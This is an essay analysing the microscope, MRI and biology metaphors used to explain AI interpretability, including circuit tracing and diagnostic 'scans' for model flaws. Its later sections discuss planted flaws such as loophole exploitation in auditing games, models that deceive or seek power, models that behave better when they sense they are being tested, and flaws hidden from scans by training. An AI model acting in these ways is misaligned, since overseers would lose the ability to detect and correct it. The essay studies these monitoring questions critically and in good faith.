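# Microscope, MRI and biology metaphors in public communication about AI interpretability

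## Interpretability research and how a metaphor works

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computation inside it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need explaining because nobody writes down the steps they follow to answer a question. Developers instead design a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the output is good. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can do this, and almost always do, without understanding the mechanisms that result.

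Developers and journalists often speak of microscopes, scans and thoughts when they explain interpretability to the public. Whether these comparisons mislead readers depends partly on what researchers have found and partly on what readers conclude from them.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in a text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

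Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer typically contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "is" comes to contain information about France. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces any negative sum with zero. For example, if a neuron has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −1, inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 = −2, so it outputs 0. Inputs of 8 and 1 give 4 − 1 = 3, so it outputs 3. This output is the neuron's activation, a term also used for any other number the model computes while processing a particular input. The weights stay the same once training ends, while the activations change with every text.

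A developer can record all of these numbers. Sharkey and colleagues note that nobody has comparable access to a living brain. But someone with a printout of the millions of activations behind "Paris" could only repeat the calculation. They could not tell from it whether the model had retrieved a fact about France or completed a stock phrase, or what it would do if the question were worded differently. The printout is only a starting point for understanding a network's decision-making, which Sharkey and colleagues define as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

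A model's correct answers do not reveal how it reached them. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Older interpretability methods could sometimes catch such errors by identifying which parts of an input had influenced a single decision. Researchers in the more ambitious field of "mechanistic" interpretability look for the specific parts and steps a model uses to solve a whole class of problems.

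### Features, sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering

Sharkey and colleagues explain why researchers have been disappointed by studying the obvious parts of a model, the ones engineers built in, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. A whole layer is too coarse to be informative, and a single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers still dispute how common this is in neurons, but it led many of them to look for patterns spread across many neurons.

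A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that researchers associate with a concept. One can think of it as a way to compute a score by adding a lot of one neuron's activation, adding a little of another's, subtracting some of a third's, and so on. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found a feature in one of its models that scored high when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. They chose the label "Golden Gate Bridge feature" after looking at the inputs on which the feature was most active. The label is therefore a hypothesis about what the pattern stands for, which further tests can support or undermine.

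To find features in bulk, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, nearly all of them active to some degree on a sentence about fog over San Francisco. The autoencoder might have 20,000 features available and use only 30 of them for this sentence, among them perhaps one for fog and one for Californian cities. In symbols, it approximates the layer's list of activations *x* as

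*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is the strength with which that feature is active. Training pushes the autoencoder to make the approximation close and, at the same time, to keep most of the *f* values at zero. These aims conflict, so the rewritten version leaves something out. The number of available features and the strength of the pressure towards zero are the researchers' choices, and different choices yield different sets of features.

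A list of features does not show how they work together. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of the model's computation. One of the clearest examples comes from a small model trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 8 makes 5. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. Researchers later worked out that the model had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. It uses sines and cosines to represent each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand. It combines the two angles through the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and finds the answer that matches the total. Researchers could explain what the parts did and why the answers were correct, but the model was tiny and the task had an exact mathematical description to compare it with.

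Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. When the Anthropic researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its usual level, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects and described itself as the bridge. This was better evidence than the label alone, because a feature that is active whenever a text mentions the bridge might have no influence on the output, and the intervention ruled that out. It did not show everything the feature does at its usual level.

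### What a reader carries from source to target

Interpretability researchers borrow the word "circuit" from electronics and "steering" from vehicles. Flusberg and Matlock (2026), in *Metaphor*, define metaphor as describing or understanding one thing in terms of another. Metaphor researchers call the familiar thing the source and the thing described the target.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people reason with metaphors as well as speak in them. Their best-known example is "time is money". Money is a limited resource, so people who think of time as money will also think of time as limited, something to budget and not to waste. *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) calls such a conclusion an entailment of the metaphor.

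In *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, Lakoff (1993) describes how English speakers often talk about love as a journey. The lovers are travellers, the relationship is their vehicle and their shared goals are the destination. When one partner says "we're stuck", the other can draw on common knowledge about stranded vehicles. The travellers can get the vehicle moving, stay in it and give up on arriving, or get out. Each option corresponds to a choice about the relationship that the speaker did not have to mention.

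Metaphors also leave things out. People who treat ideas as commodities attend to their price and overlook how they develop and die, which is easier to notice when ideas are described as living things. Lakoff and Johnson conclude that "each metaphor hides more than it highlights". Their list includes "understanding is seeing", as in "I see what you're saying" or "now I've got the whole picture", which matters particularly for interpretability. Because English speakers already treat sight as comprehension, a reader who learns that researchers can see inside a model can readily infer that they understand what they see. That inference fails for language models, because developers have always been able to see every number in them without understanding what they see.

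The conclusions readers draw from a metaphor depend on what they believe about its source, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. *Metaphor and theory change* (Boyd, 1993) summarises the philosopher Max Black's view that a metaphor applies a set of "associated implications" to its subject, and that these usually come from commonplaces. *Metaphors as models* (Humar, 2021) gives Aristotle's example of calling Achilles a lion. The audience needs to know the lion's reputation for courage, but doesn't need to know any zoology. By the same reasoning, the effect of a comparison with a scientific instrument depends on what the public thinks the instrument does.

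Wording alone is limited evidence of how people think. Flusberg and Matlock report that critics fault Lakoff and Johnson's theory for relying too heavily on language to support claims about thought. Some psychologists hold that people work through a metaphor as an analogy only while it is new, and later treat it as an ordinary category. An entailment is therefore a conclusion that readers may draw, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

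### Parts that hold, parts that fail and parts not yet tested

In her work on scientific models in the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted a comparison's implications into three groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. Both have mass, which belongs to the positive analogy, the part known to hold. Balls have colours and molecules do not, so colour belongs to the negative analogy, the part known to fail. The neutral analogy is the part not yet tested. For example, the comparison suggests that molecules might scatter off one another as balls of the same cross section would, but it cannot establish whether they do.

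Hesse also set out comparisons in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The layout makes it easier to notice when a long list of similarities proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies this layout to the philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. These similarities are real, but they support the conclusion only to the extent that orbits, rotation and moons help explain why there is life on Earth.

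The untested part of an analogy is the useful part for scientists because it suggests what to look for, but it can also mislead them. Nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a simple vibrating body. Quantum mechanics later explained that light in an entirely different way. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its untested parts proved false for atoms with more than one electron. Worse, an unproductive analogy can become so entrenched that researchers construct data to fit it.

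### Metaphors that teach and metaphors that guide research

Some metaphors explain what experts already know. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) mention the teacher who tells beginners to think of electricity as water flowing through pipes. Others help scientists work out what they do not yet know, as the solar system helped Ernest Rutherford think about the atom. The philosopher Richard Boyd made this distinction central to the study of scientific language. Boyd (1979) argued that an important class of metaphors, which he called theory-constitutive, helps scientists develop theories even in relatively mature sciences. According to Sørensen, Thellefsen and Dewi (2021), these metaphors express explanatory claims that scientists cannot yet put any other way.

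The difference between a metaphor for teaching and one that guides research affects how far a reader can trust the comparison. A teacher who compares electric current to water in pipes can use a complete theory of current to correct a pupil who takes the comparison too far. A metaphor that guides research has no finished theory behind it, so much of it may be untested, and its central term may turn out to refer to nothing. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, builds on Boyd to propose a rough criterion: a new scientific term refers to something if research eventually finds an aspect of reality roughly like what the metaphor implies, and otherwise the term is empty. "Phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things released, was empty. By this criterion, the interpretability researchers' word "circuit" refers to something if large models contain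 connected parts that carry out identifiable steps.

A metaphor of the second kind is likely to cause trouble when people take it for a lesson in settled science. Baria and Cross (2021) describe this problem in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, using the comparison of brains to computers. Neuroscientists constantly debate the comparison's accuracy and know where it is weak, but people outside the field see little of this.

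### A test, tried on the heart

These distinctions suggest a way to examine any metaphor for a piece of research, which is to list what the source implies and see where that differs from what researchers have measured. Evidence can bear on the conclusions people draw from a metaphor, because those are ordinary claims. This is so even if metaphors themselves are neither true nor false, only more or less apt, as Humar and others hold.

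The metaphor "the heart is a pump" implies that the heart drives fluid in one direction, and measurements support this. A resting adult's heart pushes out about 70 millilitres of blood per beat and beats about 70 times a minute, so it pumps nearly five litres a minute. That is roughly all the blood in the body, so the same blood must be going round. The metaphor also implies that a machine could do the heart's job. This was untested until 1953, when the surgeon John Gibbon operated on a patient's heart while a machine kept the blood moving, and the patient survived.

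The metaphor can also lead to false conclusions, such as that the heart only moves blood because a cellar pump only moves water. In the early 1980s physiologists discovered that the heart's upper chambers also release a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete salt and water. "Pump" is still a reasonable description of what the heart mainly does, but the difference matters to a surgeon who replaces the whole organ with a mechanical pump, which doesn't make the hormone.

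## The microscope and what it looks at

Interpretability researchers were already comparing their work to microscopy when they mainly studied image-recognition models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) recalled that microscopes had let scientists see cells, which led to cell biology. They proposed studying neural networks in a similar way, one neuron and one connection at a time, even if it took thousands of hours. They mainly studied InceptionV1, a model that sorts photographs into categories, and found neurons that each responded to curves at a particular angle, and a neuron that detected cars from windows above wheels.

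Chris Olah and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, used the microscope as a metaphor to guide research, and most of their ideas were untested. They offered three speculative claims about neural networks: that features are the basic units, that features connect to form circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. They likened these to the three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and noted that one of his, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

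### From single neurons to an "AI microscope"

In April 2020 OpenAI released a website called Microscope, with pictures for every significant neuron in eight image models. If one researcher described a neuron as a car detector built from a wheel detector and a window detector, others could look up all three in seconds. Many of the pictures were artificial images that software had generated to make a neuron respond strongly, so users were looking at evidence about the neuron more than at the neuron itself.

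The approach worked less well for neurons that responded to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers met the same problem in language models and turned to sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) introduced more than 400 of these for the company's Gemma 2 models and described them as "a kind of 'microscope'". The company added that researchers "hope" the autoencoders find the features a model actually uses. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company wrote that its next set of tools "acts as a microscope", with no quotation marks around the last word. The quotation marks return in the *Gemma Scope 2* model card, a page for people who download the tools, which calls a sparse autoencoder a "microscope" of sorts.

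In March 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* applied the metaphor to a more ambitious tool, announcing "a kind of AI microscope" for identifying "patterns of activity and flows of information". With this method, called circuit tracing, Anthropic's researchers wanted to show how features influence one another on the way to an answer, which a sparse autoencoder alone does not do.

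In "microscope AI," the model is the microscope and the world is the specimen. Evan Hubinger (2019) used the phrase in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* for a model that people train on data about the world and then study from the inside to find out what it has learned. His example is Google Translate. Most people use it to translate, but someone using it as a microscope would study what it learned about languages in training.

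In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire described its study of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA in the blood. Its researchers concluded that the way this DNA breaks into fragments could serve as a new kind of biomarker. They built a simpler test from this finding, and it generalized better to an independent group of people than the kinds of biomarker already in the literature. Researchers can check this sort of discovery against the world, but they have to check a discovery made with Anthropic's microscope against the model it describes.

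### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. Researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rewrites a model's activations at one point. A transcoder takes what goes into a layer's neurons and predicts what will come out, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, features that read from one layer can also contribute to the predictions for all later layers. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

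*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁*a*₁ + *W*₂*a*₂ + *W*₃*a*₃

where *a*₁ lists how strongly each feature at layer 1 is active, and *W*₁ holds the weights that turn those strengths into a contribution to layer 3. Training trades accuracy against the number of active features, as it does for an autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active on each token.

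The researchers then built a replacement model by replacing the original model's neurons with the transcoder's features and keeping the original attention heads. They tested this on a small 18-layer model, using text where the original's prediction was correct but not too easy. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time.

That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers make a special version for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between its values and the features' predictions at every layer and token, and add these differences back in as error terms. If the original computes 10 and the features add up to 8, the error term is 2, whatever the reason for the gap. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it takes information from. The corrected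 version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

Next, the researchers compute an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, a feature active at strength 4, with a weight of 0.5 to another feature, contributes 2 to it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the nodes that have little influence on the output. It can typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

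People do much of the remaining work. They read the texts on which a feature is most active, look at the words it makes more likely, and label it. They then group features that play similar roles. On a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one because the model was completing an acronym and only the letter D mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

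The result is a hypothesis about the original model, based on its replacement. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with what they expected from the graph.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the paper's introductory example, the model completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have taken a similar intermediate step, or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

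The researchers sorted the features in the attribution graph into groups with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" group increased the activity of the "Texas" group. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both increased the activity of "say Austin".

They then suppressed features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

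The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features where the Texas ones had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. It is strong evidence that the model represented the state and could use that representation to find the capital.

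The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut. In its public announcement, Anthropic left out the shortcut and told readers that the model was combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The swap supports the claim that the model combined facts, but it cannot rule out a memorized response, because a model can do both at once.

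### Looking at an approximation

Someone who looks at a slice of onion through a school microscope sees light that has passed through the onion. The Dallas graph is a less direct view of Claude. Researchers calculate the strength of each feature from the original model's activations, so when they report that "Texas" features were active, they have measured something in Claude. But the arrows between features describe the replacement model, which may produce the same output through different steps.

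Two kinds of replacement can show different numbers of steps for the same computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", in abbreviated form. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph included a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, these all collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the layer-by-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

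Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that "like any microscope, our tools are limited in what they can see", and found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The tools can miss the main step, though the comparison with a microscope may lead readers to think they miss only the finest details. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sally". The graph traced this to the earlier "Sally", but did not show why the model had picked out that word. It was probably because the word followed "Aunt", but this selection happens in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. For the same reason, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how it had recognised 1945 as the right year.

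### Labels and lenses

Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but warn against taking this too literally, because cells are well defined and the notion of a feature is still "fuzzy". A cell has a membrane whether or not anyone has named it, but the boundaries of a feature depend on how researchers train the transcoder, and its name depends on how they interpret examples.

Researchers can mislabel a feature even in arithmetic. From examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues thought that one feature stood for any sum ending in 5. They then ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, saw exactly when the feature was active, and corrected the label to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A feature about Texas can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every text about Texas. One of the features in the Dallas example turned out to respond to law and government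 in the state, which mattered little for that prompt but could matter for another.

More data may not settle such questions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers can agree on the data and the statistics but disagree about what these mean, because they started from different theories.

A reader might also expect the picture to become sharper as the instruments improve. Over about 430 years, real microscopes have gone from showing vague outlines of cells to tracking single molecules inside them, according to the Carl R. Woese Institute for Genomic Biology. Transcoders have improved in some of the same ways. As Ameisen and colleagues made theirs larger, the errors shrank and the features scored better on automated tests of interpretability.

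But larger transcoders also divided concepts more finely, which is not always an improvement. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Individual features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Sometimes a general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific feature covers, and becomes something like a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Larger transcoders were also, if anything, slightly worse at predicting how a disturbance in one layer would spread to later ones.

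Google DeepMind trained its second set of tools with a technique that it says fixes certain flaws in the first. Lindsey and colleagues think it "quite likely" that they will move on to significantly different methods. If they do, some of today's features may disappear instead of coming into focus.

### Stains, artefacts and interventions

A biologist could object that all this compares interpretability with a naive idea of microscopy. Most of what researchers know about the wiring of brains comes from prepared tissue. According to Neuro4ML, an online neuroscience course, researchers slice a brain very thinly and stain it before they put it under a microscope.

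Preparing a specimen can also create structures that were never there. From the 1950s, biologists using electron microscopes described folds in the membranes of bacteria, which they called mesosomes, and proposed functions for them. The folds largely vanished when researchers froze the bacteria quickly instead of treating them with chemicals, and most biologists now consider them artefacts.

Olah and colleagues write that the microscope seems to have languished for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. They found this encouraging because they thought some interpretability researchers worried that their work was too qualitative to be taken seriously.

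This is a good defence of the metaphor for people who know about stains and artefacts, but it is less effective for a general audience, many of whom will associate a microscope with simply looking. Even with this defence, the comparison is inexact, because a stain attaches to the cell itself, whereas a replacement model is separate software that imitates part of the original. Studying it is more like studying a working model of a cell, built by someone who could measure the real cell very precisely.

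Artefacts are also hard to recognise in an attribution graph, because a false arrow looks the same as a true one. By contrast, a scratch on a lens is "highly visible", as Olah remarked when he compared neural networks to telescopes in an earlier essay that Hubinger quotes. Anthropic said in its announcement that some of the mechanisms it saw might be artefacts of its tools. It released the software two months later, so other groups can now use the tools themselves. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Replication guards against mistakes by a single team, but teams that use the same kind of transcoder may share its artefacts.

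Interventions are a better check because researchers carry them out on the original model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as essential, arguing that pictures of a model's attention, for example, may offer clues but do not amount to a mechanistic explanation without causal tests. The microscope metaphor leaves out interventions. Researchers saw signs in the graph that Claude had used Texas as an intermediate step, but they got the strongest evidence by changing the model. Anthropic used a more fitting comparison elsewhere in its announcement, likening another intervention to the way neuroscientists alter brain activity with electrical or magnetic currents.

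However, the check is coarse. Researchers usually suppress several features at once, try the intervention over different layers and use the setting with the largest effect. Their technique also guarantees some agreement between the graph and the changes in features at earlier layers, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento". In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer.

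Even a successful intervention can suggest too simple an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 (which makes 95) while they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36. The model confidently answered 98. It seemed to have kept the tens digit and added the remaining 9 to itself to get 18. If so, suppressing the 9 instead should have made the model add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

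## The MRI and the diagnostic scan

Biologists use microscopes to find out how living things work, whereas doctors use scans to decide whether a particular patient is ill. A company about to release an AI model has a similar decision to make. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this comparison in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic and others had spent several years trying to create the equivalent of a very accurate MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

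A month earlier, Fortune (2025) had already likened Anthropic's latest tool to functional MRI, which neuroscientists use to work out which brain regions matter most for different kinds of thinking. An Anthropic information sheet compares the company's methods to the MRI and EEG recordings neuroscientists use to understand the brain. Both comparisons refer to research on how brains work in general, whereas Amodei was describing a medical test, which has to give the right answer about one patient.

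### What existed and what Amodei hoped for

Amodei hoped eventually to give the most advanced models a "brain scan", a checkup with "a high probability" of identifying many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie, deceive or seek power. Developers would use it as a doctor uses MRI, to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug and then check whether the treatment is working.

Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The two capabilities are hard to tell apart, because a method that reliably detected most problems would already be close to the scan he described. Perhaps the earlier date was the company's target and the later one its chief executive's forecast.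 Amodei worried that 5 to 10 years would be too slow, since he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic's results at that point were much more limited. Its researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, they had found about 3% at most. They had identified a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. In one experiment, teams had diagnosed a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, sometimes with the help of interpretability tools.

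Amodei mostly kept these results separate from his hopes, and he called the practice of "AI MRI" "nascent and undeveloped". But when he described how Anthropic had amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, he wrote that "the MRI of interpretability can help us develop and refine interventions", as if the machine already existed. The legal technology blog e-Discovery Team took it that way, writing in *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025) that Amodei and others had "already created early, still primitive versions of AI MRIs". In *Brain Scan for AI*, the trade publication ITdaily wrote in its headline that Amodei aimed to understand AI models by 2027, although the article gave the narrower goal of detecting most problems.

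### How often a scan is wrong

A doctor who orders an established test can find out how often it is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Patients usually want to know how likely they are to be ill given their result. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not. Both predictive values depend on how common the disease is, as well as on the test.

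Suppose developers scan 1,000 models, 10 of which have a hidden flaw. The scan has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These numbers are invented, but they would be respectable for a medical test.

| | Scan raises an alarm | Scan is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No hidden flaw | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of about 59 alarms are real, or roughly 15%. Flawed models are so rare in this example that a small error rate among the 990 sound ones produces most of the alarms.

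The clean results look better, because only 1 of about 941 cleared models has the flaw. But 99% of the models were sound before anyone scanned them, so the developers need to know how much the scan has added. If *p* is the share of models with the flaw, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity, the chance that a cleared model is flawed is

(1 − *s*)*p* / [(1 − *s*)*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)]

With the numbers above, this comes to about 0.1%, down from 1% before the scan. If the sensitivity were 50%, it would be about 0.5%. If the sensitivity were 5%, it would still be 1%, so the clean result would provide no information. Developers who don't know the sensitivity can't tell which of these cases applies.

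A clean result is also less reassuring when flaws are common. If 500 of the 1,000 models had the flaw, the original scan would clear 475 sound models and 50 flawed ones, so nearly one in ten cleared models would be flawed. Nobody knows what share of models have a flaw such as a tendency to deceive, and the share would depend on what counts as deception.

Anthropic's 2027 goal mainly concerns sensitivity, since detecting "most" problems means catching more than half of them. To test whether a tool does that, researchers need models whose problems they have established in some other way. Amodei's wording sets no explicit limit on false alarms.

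### Practising on planted flaws

Radiologists learned the signs of disease by comparing scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found. Interpretability researchers have few confirmed cases to learn from, so they make their own. In Anthropic's auditing game, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. Amodei reported that multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

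The game showed that people can diagnose a hidden problem in a model, and that interpretability can contribute. It is weaker evidence that interpretability alone is enough, because Amodei credited the tools in only some of the successful investigations and did not mention how many teams had failed. The blue teams also knew that something was wrong, like a radiologist who has heard in advance that the patient has a tumour. The game therefore could not measure how often they would have raised a false alarm about a model with no hidden problem.

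By 2026, AI agents were carrying out similar investigations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tested a tool that turns a model's activations into written descriptions. Agents with this tool outperformed the baselines on a benchmark where they had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without access to that model's training data.

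A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, raised this concern about tests of the J-lens, an Anthropic method for listing words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say later. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he was "very impressed" that the J-lens gave clues to a planted habit that had taken many researchers a while to identify. But he suspected that training a model to misbehave disturbs its internals, for example by keeping the subject of the training constantly active. If natural flaws leave fainter traces, tests on planted flaws will make the tools seem more sensitive than they are.

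Researchers can also lack correct answers to check a tool against. Anthropic compared the J-lens with other tools on a set of auditing cases, and some of the reference answers depended on natural language autoencoders. Nanda found these answers plausible but was not confident they were right. A hospital would have the same problem if it checked a new scanner against an older one whose accuracy nobody had established.

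### Scans before release

Anthropic has used some of these tools on models before release. During its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, natural language autoencoders helped diagnose several safety-relevant behaviours. They also revealed cases of unspoken "evaluation awareness", in which the model's internal state indicated that it was in a test although it had not written this anywhere. This matters to auditors because a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

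Training rewards these autoencoders for descriptions from which a second network can reconstruct the original activations, but does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, which makes the audit results more convincing than the descriptions would be alone. The results are evidence that the tool can find real problems, but an audit of a model with unknown flaws cannot show how many it missed.

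Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The company argues that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across the board, and that it doesn't yet know about, is "very unlikely". It bases this on four grounds, including its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misaligned ones. One of the four rests on its audit, which it calls an alignment assessment, and for that ground it says only "unlikely".

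*Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (Heaven, 2026), published in MIT Technology Review, quotes a medical comparison less flattering than Amodei's. Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, had tried the J-lens and thought it "very good and interesting work", but he warned that something can be present in a model without showing up in the J-lens. He likened this to "having an x-ray" when you really want a Star Trek tricorder (a fictional handheld scanner) "that shows you everything". For auditing, he added, "you probably want more of a guarantee".

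McGrath has good reason to want interpretability to succeed, so hostility to the field can't explain his warning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports that Anthropic took part in a $50 million investment in the company. Amodei also thanked McGrath for feedback on drafts of the MRI essay.

Doctors manage well with partial views because they know what each one leaves out. An x-ray shows bone clearly and soft tissue poorly, so a doctor who suspects a torn ligament orders a different test. Researchers know some of the J-lens's gaps, such as Nanda's point that it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. But researchers don't have a complete anatomy of a language model, which they would need to work out what else the J-lens misses.

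The medical comparison also fails for follow-up scans that check whether treatment has worked, because a tumour does not adapt to the MRI machine. If developers keep training a model until its scan is clean, they may remove the flaw or only the signs of it that the scan can detect. In a footnote, Amodei advises developers to be "very hesitant" to train production models directly on interpretability results. He also warns against using the scan too many times to guide changes in training, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the model. Developers who follow this advice have to limit how often they repeat the cycle of scanning and treatment that Amodei describes in the main text.

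### Google DeepMind changes its aims

Amodei wanted a scan because outward behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He wrote that testing a model by talking to it is a bit like trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them. Nanda replied to this general line of argument in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He agreed that behavioural methods are flawed, but thought people held them to a standard that interpretability could not meet either. He recommended a portfolio of safeguards, including scenarios that try to trick a model into revealing its intentions, with interpretability as one "valuable component".

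Amodei and Nanda disagree more about what developers should plan for than about current tools. Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic test and wanted to speed up its development. Nanda thought developers should prepare for a future in which no single test is reliable.

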